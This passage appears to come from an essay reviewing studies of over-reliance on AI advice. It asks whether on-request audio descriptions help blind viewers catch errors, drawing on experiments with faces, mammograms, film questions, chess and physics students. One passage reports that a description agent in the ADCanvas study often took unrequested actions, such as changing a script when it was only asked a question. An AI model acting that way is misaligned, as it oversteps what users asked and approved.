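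The formula assumes that people who don't ask never agree with the AI by accident. In the meal task some probably did, because they could pick the same wrong ingredient on their own. If 10% of the people who didn't ask made the AI's mistake, they would account for 3 of the 48 percentage points. The other 45 would come from the people who asked, which means that 64% of them accepted the advice, the same rate as when it appeared automatically. So the people who asked could have been more critical, equally critical or less critical of the advice, depending on how many people asked and how often the others made the AI's mistake on their own, and the pooled 48% doesn't show either number.

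Suppose the software has 40 descriptions ready for a video, 36 right and 4 wrong, and a blind viewer believes everything she hears. With automatic narration, she accepts all 4 wrong descriptions. If she has to press a key to hear each description and does so for half of them, on average she accepts 2 wrong descriptions and misses 18 right ones. Her over-reliance per available description halves, although she listens no more critically than before. Software that left out every second description would reduce it by the same amount on average.

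### Faces and mammograms

To find out whether asking makes people more critical, researchers need to give the same advice on request and automatically, either to the same people or to randomly assigned groups. Few studies have done this and also measured how people respond to wrong advice. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), a study of 66 people playing a game, compared help that players requested with a button and help that arrived after they had been idle for a time they had set. It examined how players experienced the help, but not whether they accepted bad help.

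*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test. In the first experiment, 80 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. A face-recognition model gave the right answer for 92.5% of the 160 pairs. Its answer appeared with the photographs for half the pairs, and participants had to press a key to see it for the other half. The team varied the order of the two conditions and which pairs were used in each.

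When they had the choice, participants asked for the model's answer on only 26.5% of pairs. Their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between having to ask and getting the answer automatically. When the model was right, they were slightly more accurate with automatic advice. When it was wrong, they were somewhat more accurate if they had to ask, but that difference wasn't significant.

Kokje and colleagues separated the pairs on which people had asked for the model's answer from those on which they hadn't. When the model was wrong, people did best if they hadn't asked. If they had asked, they did no better than when the answer appeared automatically, and their average was the lowest of the three. They also agreed with the model more often after asking than when its answer appeared automatically, though mostly when the model was right. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask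 because they are uncertain, so over-reliance doesn't fall among those who ask.

This fits the invented example well, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers randomised the conditions, but people chose which pairs to ask about, presumably the harder ones, and might have accepted automatic advice on those pairs just as readily. The model was also wrong on only six pairs per person in each condition, so if people asked about these as often as the rest, they requested a wrong answer fewer than 130 times in the whole study.

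An earlier experiment made a similar comparison, using help that was wrong more often. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had 20 people with no medical training search mammograms for cancers, and analysed the results of 19. They looked at 1,000 images with automatic help and 1,000 with help on request, in an order that varied between people. One image in ten contained a cancer. The help was red boxes around suspicious areas, and a quarter of the healthy images had a box by mistake. When help was on request, people answered first, then decided whether to see any box and could change their answer.

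| | Automatic | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| False alarms on healthy images | 30% | 17% |

Participants chose to check for a box on only 34% of images. Having to ask nearly halved their false alarms, but they also missed more cancers. Their d′ was almost identical in the two conditions (p = .98), so they seem to have reported cancer less often, both when it was present and when it wasn't, without getting better at telling the difference.

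Kunar also looked separately at the images that people chose to check. When a healthy image had a mistaken box, people who asked to see it raised more false alarms than they did with automatic boxes (p = .02). They had already searched the image and committed to an answer, so they had more opportunity to think for themselves than someone who just presses a key, but this didn't protect them when the box was wrong. As with the faces, they may have asked about images that already looked suspicious to them.

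In both experiments, people who didn't ask could still look for themselves. A participant who ignored the face-recognition model could usually still tell whether the photographs matched. A blind viewer who doesn't ask about the dumplings avoids a wrong description but still doesn't know how to fold the dough.

### Questions about films

People asked far more often when they had little information. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got these questions wrong, so that following its advice couldn't be a sensible way to delegate the work. Stronger models often answered most of the questions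 correctly.

In one study of 843 people, participants in the AI groups could click to see the model's answer. The next study, of 853 people, was the same except that the answer appeared automatically. Each study also had groups without AI. In every condition, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, and the researchers reminded them of this at each question.

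| | Declined, no money | Declined, money | Correct, no money | Correct, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, no AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| First study, AI on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Second study, no AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Second study, AI automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

When no money was involved, people without AI declined to answer about a third of the questions. People with AI almost never declined, whether or not they had to ask for it, and they got far fewer questions right. An earlier experiment in the series, with 812 people and advice on request, also measured confidence. Without money at stake, people who could ask the AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without AI. Having to ask may make people stop and think, but it didn't make these people doubt the advice they received.

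There is no consistent sign that having to ask for advice made people more critical of it. Accuracy was slightly higher when people had to ask than when advice was automatic (11% against 7% without money, and 16% against 14% with it), but people who had to ask skipped some of the advice. They asked on an average of 5.27 of the six questions (88%) without money and 4.53 (76%) with it. If they did as well on the remaining questions as people who had no AI, they were right on about 9% of the questions they asked about without money and about 12% with it, compared with 7% and 14% for automatic advice. If they skipped the advice mostly when they already knew the answer, their accuracy after asking would have been lower still.

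Comparing the two studies also gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning people to requested or automatic advice would, because differences in who signed up for each study could affect the results. The groups without AI scored almost the same in both studies, which makes a large difference between the participants less likely. But a gap of two to four percentage points is too small to support a strong conclusion.

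Money had a clearer effect. It made people ask for less advice, which could explain why those with a button became more accurate. But money also doubled accuracy, from 7% to 14%, when the advice appeared automatically. Those people couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so they must have rejected more of it. People therefore became more critical when money was at stake, even if they didn't have to ask for advice. Similarly, people may scrutinize a description more when it tells them which pill bottle they are holding than when it describes a taco, whether or not they had to ask for it.

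The experiment with film questions is in one respect the closest of these to description, because participants depended on a machine for visual details they couldn't see at the time. If blind viewers behave similarly, they will ask often when they need to know something, and having to press a key will spare them few wrong descriptions. But the researchers' questions told participants exactly what to ask about, whereas a silent event in a video gives a blind viewer no cue to ask. The advice was also nearly always wrong, while most descriptions from current systems are right. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether people would stop declining to the same extent with a mostly accurate AI.

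### Asking for a second opinion

Asking seems to work differently when people already have an answer and want to check it. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had 336 people decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each of the 20 reviews came with an AI's answer, which was wrong for five of them. One group saw only this answer. The other groups could also click to see another person's opinion, which matched the AI's answer often in some groups and less often in others.

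Most people never clicked the button for a second opinion; only 31 (34%) in the group with frequent agreement and 44 (39%) in the other did. Across everyone who had the button, over-reliance on the AI didn't fall significantly, but under-reliance rose, meaning that people were more likely to reject the AI when it was right. This is odd, given that most of them never used the button. Perhaps they took the offer of a second opinion as a sign that the first was unreliable.

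The results look better for the 31 people who asked for a second opinion at least once. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with someone similar in age, education and other characteristics from the group without second opinions. Those who asked accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, while their matches accepted 61% (p = .009). Under-reliance was not significantly higher among those who asked. Among the 44 people whose second opinions agreed with the AI less often, over-reliance also fell, but under-reliance rose.

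That is the most encouraging figure in this research for people who want users to ask, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of 31 pairs. Matching participants by education doesn't control for how much they doubted the AI. Sceptical participants are more likely to click for a second opinion and more likely to reject the first one, so some of those who clicked might have rejected the AI's answers even without the button.

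A second experiment by Kokje and colleagues suggests that doubt does play a part. Its 77 participants always saw the face-recognition model's answer, and could press a key to see how similar the model had rated the two faces. They did so on only 12.6% of pairs. When they asked for the rating, they agreed with the model less often than when they didn't ask or when the rating appeared automatically. The researchers think that people request an answer when they can't decide, and request more information about an answer when they suspect it is wrong. But in this experiment, people who asked for the rating made more mistakes, mainly by rejecting right answers.

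A viewer who presses a key when she hears "do it like this" is requesting an answer. The results on second opinions apply only if she then checks that answer, by asking whether the meat is really chicken or sending the frame to a second model. Even then the comparison is loose, because Lu and colleagues' participants could read the film review themselves and decide which opinion was right. If two models give the viewer different answers and nobody in the video names the meat, she may learn only that one of them is wrong.

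### What a request makes people think about

Other designs meant to force people to think have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would be violent.

The details of a design also seem to matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and decide whether to accept the resulting draft. Before deciding, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would change if one step were different, and some had to do both. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without raising mental effort. Doing both worked no better than identifying assumptions alone. People thought considering a different step was more helpful than identifying assumptions,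 although it was less effective.

These exercises made people think about a particular weakness in the AI's work, but someone can click a request button on every question without first considering the answer, as many participants in the film studies may have done. Viewers in *Describe Now* who waited for a phrase like "do it like this" may have had a guess to compare with the description, but those who pressed at random or constantly may have had none.

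A system could make viewers think more by having them say what they want to know before it describes anything. The woman looking for her keys with Be My AI wanted to do this. In the dumpling example, a viewer might ask, "Is she folding the dough or rolling it?" If the answer was about soy sauce, she would have a reason to doubt it. But if the software wrongly said that the presenter was rolling the dough, the answer would fit her question, and asking wouldn't help her notice the mistake.

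## Can a user who cannot see the picture catch a wrong description?

A request key lets a viewer decide when to hear a description, but it does not make the description more accurate. Users can accept right descriptions and reject wrong ones only if they have some way to tell them apart, so designers should perhaps worry less about who controls the timing and more about whether users can check what they hear.

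### What a check costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people over-rely on AI when checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Accepting an AI's answer takes almost no effort. The alternative is to work out the answer alone or verify the AI's answer, and people weigh the time and effort this takes against the benefit of being right. On this account, over-reliance is a choice that depends on effort and reward, and designers can change it.

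The team tested this with 731 people who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people over-relied on the AI just as much when it explained its answer as when it didn't. In harder mazes, where finding the exit alone took much more effort, explanations reduced over-reliance because they made checking the AI's answer comparatively easy. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when people earned more for a right answer.

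We can write a simplified version of this trade-off for a single description. A check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × cost of acting on the error > cost of the check

Suppose someone uses an app to read the cooking time on a frozen meal. He thinks one reading in 20 is wrong, a wrong time would waste 20 minutes, and a second app would reveal half of the errors. Checking with the second app would save him 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 minutes on average. If he needs a minute to open it and take another photograph, he is better off trusting the first reading. If the label is on a bottle of medicine, an error could do so much more harm that he should probably phone somebody.

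Everyone in the maze experiments could see the maze. To check a description, a blind person may need another app, another photograph, an object within reach or a sighted person with time to help. The theory therefore predicts that blind users will let more errors through than sighted users, even if both are equally careful.

In the formula, the chance of an error is also only the user's estimate. Someone who rarely discovers mistakes will think they are rare, check less, and discover even fewer.

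Choosing when to hear a description barely changes this calculation, though checking may take slightly less effort if the video has already stopped.

### Explaining away a wrong caption

In an early study, *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues observed six blind and visually impaired people using automatic captions for pictures on social media. When a caption didn't fit the rest of a post, participants tended to trust it and imagine details that would make the two fit, rather than treat the mismatch as a reason to check. For example, if a friend writes "Happy birthday, Mum" above a picture that the software describes as a man on a skateboard, a reader might conclude that the party was at a skate park.

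The researchers then tested different wordings online with 100 blind and visually impaired people. People were more likely to blame the caption for a mismatch when it emphasised the chance of being wrong, and more likely to assume that some detail was missing when it emphasised the chance of being right. The two wordings can carry the same information, since an 80% chance of being right is a 20% chance of being wrong.

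These captions came from software much weaker than today's and were often wrong in ways that should have aroused suspicion. Morris (2020), in *AI and Accessibility*, recalls that people over-trusted them "even when the output made little sense". Morris also describes research in which wrong output from computer vision harmed blind users' understanding of an image so much that even human help couldn't fully correct it. If that is generally true, checking a description is less useful after someone has formed a mental picture from it than before.

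### How blind people check descriptions

People who use these tools regularly are more sceptical than the early research might suggest. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people who used visual assistance apps at least weekly. Many had learned what the apps were bad at by testing them in situations where they already knew the answer. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar didn't sell. Another heard an app describe a cat as a rattlesnake.

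Users also checked descriptions with their other senses. An app described one person's frozen food as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", but the packet felt like corn on the cob. Another person rejected an app's description of a shirt as light blue because it felt like the lavender one. These checks take seconds, but they work only for things people can touch and already know.

Other checks took more effort. A school employee asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone, then called the number to see whether the phone would ring. The call went to the school counsellor. The same person once doubted that the staff lounge had a vending machine and asked a colleague, who confirmed that it did. Participants planned ahead to ask somebody they trusted about important matters and asked whoever was around about minor ones.

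Comparing apps could reveal an error without resolving it. When one participant photographed a room with TapTapSee and Seeing AI, one app reported a clock and the other a hat. At least one app was wrong about the object, but the participant couldn't tell which.

Interviewees also disagreed about whether apps should report a confidence score. Some thought a low score would save time because they would know to find a person to read the document. Others didn't want more to listen to, and one doubted that the software could measure its own accuracy without the original document to compare against. People can also have trouble telling whether an error comes from the software or from their photograph. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a survey of people who use Be My AI and Seeing AI, respondents were on average only between "slightly" and "somewhat" confident that they would know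 why a photograph wasn't good enough.

Many of the mistakes that Alharbi and colleagues' participants caught were implausible. People can easily work out that "dot corn" at the end of a web address should be "dot com". A plausible mistake is much harder to notice. Seeing AI read the date 10/01 on one person's work document as a deadline of October 1, but the date meant January 10. The survey likewise found that partly correct captions can be harder to assess. As models improve, they will probably make fewer absurd mistakes, so people may catch a smaller share of the remaining ones by common sense.

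Most of these methods work worse for video. A viewer can't feel the dumpling on the screen or photograph it from another angle, so she has to check the description mainly against the soundtrack.

### Trust in two diary studies

Two diary studies show how trust changed as the models improved. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), 16 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using an app that described their photographs and asked them to rate each description. The app used a Microsoft captioning model of the kind common before multimodal models. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 people who used an app built on GPT-4o in late 2024. This app also answered questions about each photograph.

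| | Captioning model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with the top accuracy score | 32% | 92% |
| Average trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.76 | 4.13 |

The newer trust score is about 3.07 when converted to the older four-point scale. The comparison is rough because the participants differed and the researchers scored accuracy differently. Still, people trusted the better system more, which is what we would want.

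People can't tell which descriptions are wrong just from knowing that a system is usually right. Gonzalez and colleagues chose their trust scale to measure how willing people were to act on a description, and found that the scores didn't consistently match the descriptions' accuracy. People could sometimes work out what they needed from a poor description.

The newer study has a more worrying gap, because the 92% covers only the first description of each photograph. Participants then asked 549 questions that a sighted person could have answered from the photograph. GPT-4o answered 57% of them correctly and gave at least partly false answers to 22%. It did worst on the 156 questions about text or graphics. It answered 118 of these, and 54 of its answers contained something false, such as a dose of 200mg when the label listed 100mg. It refused to answer most of the rest.

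Participants gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to only 26 of the 446 diary entries they completed. We can't compare this directly with the number of false answers, since one entry might contain several questions and people rated each entry as a whole. Low ratings typically came after someone discovered a mistake by acting on an answer or asking a sighted person. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese. The app told him none was visible, but a friend standing nearby said there was. Without the friend, he would have had little reason to give a low rating.

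One participant gradually stopped cross-checking after many accurate answers. This makes sense on the cost-benefit account, because a check is worth less when errors seem rare. But stopping is dangerous if the accurate answers were about scenery and the next question is about a pill bottle.

These results also complicate the case for letting users ask. The answers people requested were less accurate than the descriptions they got automatically after taking a photograph, probably because people tend to ask about harder things, such as small print and hidden details. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do much better. But users can't assume that a system that describes a kitchen well will be as reliable when asked about the label on a jar.

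### Showing users where descriptions disagree

Software can compare the apps' descriptions for the user. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that sends a picture and a question three times to each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another model splits the nine answers into small factual claims and groups the claims about the same thing. It then produces a single description, with the alternatives joined by "or", and a short summary of what the answers agree on, where they conflict and what only some of them mention.

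Fifteen blind people, some with light perception, each tried to find unreliable claims about nine pictures, with up to four minutes per picture. They heard a single description for three pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined description and summary for the last three. The team varied which pictures went with which format.

| | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
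|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims found | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims found | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The claims flagged per picture also include opinions and a few irrelevant remarks. Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined format as with a single description, and thought its output was much less reliable.

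With the combined format, participants found 91 incorrect or speculative claims and wrongly flagged 13 sound ones, compared with 18 and 5 for a single description. A larger share of their suspicions were justified, so they seem not to have become suspicious of everything. However, one participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

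The figure of 4.9 probably overstates how much better people became at catching errors. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more errors to find. Chen and colleagues counted the errors people found but did not measure the share they missed. They also told participants to look for unreliable claims, which people rarely do when they just want to know what is in a picture.

All nine pictures were deliberately difficult (blurred, hard for models to interpret, or a matter of taste), so lower trust was appropriate. A study would also need easy pictures, where trust should stay high, to show that the tool helps people match their trust to accuracy. If people lost just as much trust in correct descriptions because the models had worded them differently, the tool would have made them more cautious but no better at judging accuracy.

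When participants read a single description with no others to compare, they had little to judge it by. Before the study, they had rated the reliability of AI descriptions in general at an average of 4.56 out of 7, yet they gave these difficult ones 5.78. Of the 24 claims they flagged, they found 13 too short on detail. Another five contained hesitant wording, which helps only if it appears where the description is likely to be wrong. One participant trusted the description of a chart of Taylor Swift's references to alcohol because it "sounded more factual", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

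Comparison also takes time. Thirteen participants found the full list too much to process, because a screen reader reads it one line at a time and the listener has to remember the earlier lines. Eleven liked the summary best. In terms of the cost-benefit account, the summary made the evidence in the list easier to use without adding to it.

### Exploring a picture and questioning a draft

People can also check a description by exploring the picture themselves. ImageExplorer, which Jaewook Lee and colleagues built in 2022, let blind people move a finger across a picture on a touchscreen to hear what was where, then explore the parts of an object. If a caption mentioned a dog on a sofa, for example, a user might explore the picture and find no sofa. In a study with 12 blind participants, exploration generally made people more sceptical of imperfect captions.

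Such scepticism is useful if people become more doubtful of wrong captions than of right ones. The method also depends on the caption and the labels under the user's finger having different errors. If the software has mistaken a fox for a dog in both, exploring the picture will seem to confirm the mistake.

In *ADCanvas*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied people who check descriptions as part of their work. Their tool helps blind and low-vision creators write audio description for a video, using a Gemini model that drafts text and answers questions. Twelve creators, some of them professional describers, used it on three short videos. The researchers describe the creators' attitude as "trust but verify".

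One participant noticed that a draft script for a recipe video jumped from raw batter to a finished cake. He couldn't see the video, but he knew that the batter had to be baked, so he asked the agent how that was done. The agent said that the cake had been in a microwave. He then asked whether a microwave was visible. It wasn't, and the information came from text on the screen, so he had the agent add the on-screen instructions to the script.

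Another participant wondered why the draft called the chocolate chips optional. When he asked where the video described them that way, the agent cited the same line of the script he was asking about. He learned that the words "chocolate chips optional" were on the screen only after he asked whether any text was displayed. A less experienced user might have accepted the agent's first answer as confirmation.

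Li and colleagues found false information in four of the agent's 68 answers to visual questions. More often, in 18 responses, the agent did something other than what people had asked, mostly by taking unrequested actions such as changing the script when somebody had only asked a question. Participants wanted to approve changes first. This control over what the machine does with its output may matter more to a creator than control over when it speaks.

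The study shows that blind people can question a draft skilfully, but not how many errors they catch. Few of the answers were false, and the team didn't report whether participants noticed the ones that were. The creators could also pause the video for as long as they liked, while someone watching a film for pleasure is less likely to stop and ask several questions about one object.

### When every answer is right

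Research on 3D modelling suggests that checking for errors isn't enough. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), Kim, Oskiper and colleagues had ten blind and low-vision people listen to descriptions of 3D models, ask questions and reproduce the shapes in clay. Researchers played the AI and answered from prepared scripts, so that software mistakes wouldn't affect the results. Participants then asked for one change to the model, as if instructing an AI.

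The descriptions gave people a general idea of a shape but consistently gave them too little information to specify a change. To edit an object, people needed to know about features they hadn't known to ask about. Suppose someone asks for a thicker handle on a mug without knowing that the handle covers part of a raised pattern. The edit will spoil the pattern even if every answer she got was correct.

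Kim and colleagues conclude that descriptions alone are unlikely to be enough for accessible 3D modelling. They want developers to test whether descriptions are complete, precise enough to express a change and easy to navigate, as well as accurate. Their evidence comes from ten people, only two of whom had done any 3D modelling before, and someone watching a film needs far less geometric detail than someone editing a mug. But all the remedies that check claims already made can miss omissions. Comparing nine descriptions, for example, can't reveal a white cane that none of them mentions.

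### Whether asking again is a check

Asking the same system again is often the easiest way to check a description. A viewer who doubts that the meat is chicken can press the key again and get another answer in seconds, without opening another app or finding a sighted person. User-initiated delivery helps because the video has stopped and she is already in the habit of asking, whereas narration that continues without a pause gives her less opportunity to ask again.

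A second answer is good evidence only if it could easily have differed from the first. Suppose a model misreads one label in ten. If its errors were independent, three readings of a label would all be wrong only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if a blurred digit causes the same misreading every time, all three will be wrong one time in ten, and the user will be more confident each time she hears the mistake.

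In a sample description of a living room from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o called the top of a coffee table marble in all three of its answers, while Claude called it glass in all three. Someone who asked either model three times would have heard the same answer each time. The conflict appeared only when the tool compared different models. Even then, counting answers wouldn't show which one is right, because different models can make the same mistake, especially when they all work from the same blurred photograph.

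Asking again within the same conversation is an even weaker check. The apps in *ADCanvas* and the GPT-4o diary study sent the model the earlier conversation with each new question, so the model had its first answer as input when it produced the second. This can lead to a repeated error, as one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees found when Be My AI described his white cane as a hiking pole. He asked which of the two it was, and the app still called it a hiking pole. He knew what he had been holding, but someone asking about an unfamiliar object might have taken the repeated answer as confirmation.

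A changed answer also does not prove that the first was wrong. When Be My AI changed the price it gave for the dog bed, for example, it may only have repeated the user's figure.

Users can make a second question more informative by asking about something they can verify. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study said he could feel whether a medicine bottle was square or round, and that if a model got the shape wrong, he would be less inclined to believe its description of the label. A viewer can similarly ask what a presenter is holding just after the presenter has named it. A wrong answer gives the user reason to doubt later answers, though a right one doesn't guarantee that they will be correct.

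Viewers make all of these checks only when they doubt a description, and a plausible error gives them no reason to doubt it, so the system may be better placed to act first. For a recorded video, software could compare several models' descriptions before the viewer presses play and mark the claims on which they conflict. For live video, where there is no time to read out the alternatives, Chen and colleagues suggest using a higher pitch or a questioning tone for doubtful claims, but they haven't tested this. Viewers would also have to learn that an ordinary tone means only that the models' descriptions agreed, and that these might agree but still be wrong, for example if every model misidentified pork as chicken.

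## Do people know when to ask, and what does judging it cost them?

A viewer with a request key has to keep guessing whether the screen is showing something that the soundtrack leaves out. One participant in Cheema and colleagues' *Describe Now* gave the example of Seth Meyers's comedy show, which often puts silly graphics on the screen. If Meyers said something and paused, and the audience laughed, the participant would press the key to find out what the picture was.

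This case is easy because a viewer can tell from the laughter that there is something to see and when it appears. The soundtrack usually gives her far fewer clues, and she has to weigh the chance of learning something against the trouble of stopping the video.

### When a request is worth making

We can write this choice as a formula:

gain from asking = p·q·V − (1 − q)·L − c

Here p is the chance that the picture adds something she wants to know, and q is the chance that the description is correct. V is the value of a correct description when the picture adds something, L is the loss from believing a wrong one, and c is the burden of asking, such as the interruption.

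This example uses invented numbers for the dumpling video: p = 0.5, q = 0.9, V = 10, L = 20 and c = 1. The harm from a wrong description is twice the benefit of a useful one, because a wrong description could ruin the dumplings. The gain is 4.5 − 2 − 1 = 1.5, so the viewer should press the key.

However, she has to estimate p from the sound and q from her experience with the software, and either estimate could be off:

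| | Her p | Her q | Gain she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| She judges both correctly | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| She hears little and thinks nothing is happening | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| She assumes that descriptions are always right | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

If she thinks nothing is happening, she doesn't press and misses an average gain of 1.5. If she assumes descriptions are always right, she presses at this moment, as she should, but she will also press at many moments when she shouldn't. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile only when p is above one in three, but someone who believes every description will ask whenever p is above one in ten.

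The threshold also depends on the stakes. If her loss from a wrong description would be only 2, because she is merely curious about the presenter's kitchen, she should ask whenever p is above about 13%. A viewer who asks more often during a comedy than while cooking may therefore be judging well in both cases.

The formula leaves out the effort of deciding whether to press, which she makes even when she doesn't press. Suppose she considers pressing 20 times a minute and the effort of each decision reduces her benefit by 0.1. She then loses 2 a minute, more than she gains from one well-chosen request. A viewer could therefore benefit from every description she asks for and still be worse off with the key than without it. This may be part of why some participants in *Describe Now* found the keys tiring.

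Practice should improve her estimates, but it mostly corrects the mistake of asking when there is nothing new to hear. She notices a wasted request as soon as she presses the key, but if she doesn't press it, she usually doesn't find out what she missed. That is true even of something like the white cane, where p was 1 and, with the other numbers unchanged, a request would have gained her 6. Experience may therefore teach people to ask less often, even if they were already asking too little.

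### How much time the pauses take

The time a request takes is easier to estimate. If we assume the synthetic voice reads 150 words a minute, a 25-word description stops the video for 10 seconds. Viewers in *Describe Now* asked for a description every 5.9 seconds of the animated film on average, or about ten times a minute. At that rate, these short descriptions would add roughly 100 seconds to each minute of film. In the chemistry lesson, where the average gap was 12.3 seconds, they would add about 50 seconds to each minute.

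Long descriptions take much more time than short ones. At the 100-word limit, each would stop the video for 40 seconds. If a viewer made the average number of requests of each kind, short descriptions would add at most 54 seconds to a video and long ones at most 143. Together, that is more than three minutes, for videos of less than two. Long descriptions would account for nearly three quarters of the added time, although people asked for them less often.

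These are upper estimates, because many descriptions were shorter than the limit and listeners could halve the time by doubling the speed of the voice. Scheduled narration would take just as long if it paused the video for the same number of words.

A viewer has to stop the video before she knows what she will hear, while a describer who plans the narration can decide which details are worth a pause. After the cooking video, one participant complained of hearing about a food processor and flowers elsewhere in the kitchen, which had nothing to do with the recipe.

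Some participants suggested spreading the effort over more than one viewing. One would watch a video alone first and ask for many descriptions, then watch it with other people and ask only when she had forgotten what happened. Another described using short descriptions the first time through a do-it-yourself video and long ones later, when he wanted a specific detail. Watching twice takes even more time, but people have a much better idea of where the gaps are on the second viewing.

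### Chess students with a help button

Education researchers have followed people for much longer than the single session in *Describe Now*. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave 216 chess students a training app for 12 weeks. Glessmer (2026) summarises their paper, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. The students belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger.

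The students played against a chess engine set to their level. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, every student got automatic alerts at important positions. An alert told the student that there was an optimal move without revealing it. After the student moved, the app either confirmed that they had found it or showed and explained the move they had missed. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button they could press at any time to see the best move and the idea behind it.

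Students with only the alerts improved by 64%, and students who also had the button improved by 30%. Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students with the button pressed it about 5 times a game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. They did better than the others in training games, where they had the button, but substantially worse in tests without it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained when the researchers retested the students weeks later.

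The students knew they were asking too much. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the students with the button picked "no tips", the most popular answer in that group.

Skill didn't protect students from overusing the button. More motivated students, judged by how many hours a week they had spent on chess before the study, lost less from having the button, but even the most motivated learned less with it than without it.

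The students could tell that a request would do them little good in the long run, but they made it anyway because it solved the problem in front of them. A tutorial on when to press the key might have a similarly small effect on viewers who ask for too many descriptions.

### What the button added besides control

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing when to get help. Students with the button could choose the moment, but they also got more help, and the button gave them the move, whereas alerts left other students to find it themselves. Students with the button might have learned just as little if the app had shown them the same moves at the same moments without being asked.

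The pattern of losses suggests that seeing the answers caused much of the harm. Students lost most when they asked for help with positions that were difficult but within their reach, where they would have learned by struggling. Asking about positions that were trivial or far too hard had little effect.

Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made training less rewarding. Less practice probably explains only part of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, 24% fewer games would have reduced the 64% gain to about 49%, not 30%.

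The chess students' alerts resemble the sounds proposed for video, and those sounds might lead viewers to trust silence too much. The students who got alerts did well in tests without AI help, so 12 weeks of alerts don't seem to have left them unable to play well on their own.

This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to train without alerts. We don't know whether students who trained that way would have become even more watchful. Club members who hadn't taken part in the study improved less than either group, but they hadn't used the platform at all. Chess players can also still study the whole board when they get no alert, whereas a blind viewer who hears no tone has only the soundtrack to study.

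### Physics students who waited until the next day

Help on request doesn't always hurt learning. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a five-week experiment with physics students at a high school in southwest China, with results analysed for 266 of them. The school didn't allow smart devices in classrooms, so everything was done on paper. Students marked problems they had got wrong or found difficult, teachers scanned the sheets, and the students received AI-generated feedback the next day.

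Students in one group had to say what they wanted, such as a hint, an explanation of a concept or more practice problems. Another group only marked the problems, and the software chose the kind of feedback. A control group got no AI feedback. Dai and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of help on exam scores, compared with the control group, in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are):

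| | Student chose the kind of help | Software chose the kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Top third | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Middle third | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Bottom third | −0.20 | −0.02 |

Only the 0.38 effect was statistically significant. Dai and colleagues conclude that high achievers benefit from full control, which is plausible. They also conclude that sharing control with the software was less effective, but this doesn't follow, because the two effects were close in the top third and the averages in the rest of the class were slightly better when the software chose. About half the students in each group never used the system, which would have made any effect harder to detect.

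In interviews, five out of six students from the lower two thirds admitted they had only glanced at the feedback or looked over the problems without trying them. The top students worked through it, and some made personal notebooks from their feedback sheets. So the high achievers may just have made better use of the feedback, rather than being better at knowing when to ask for it.

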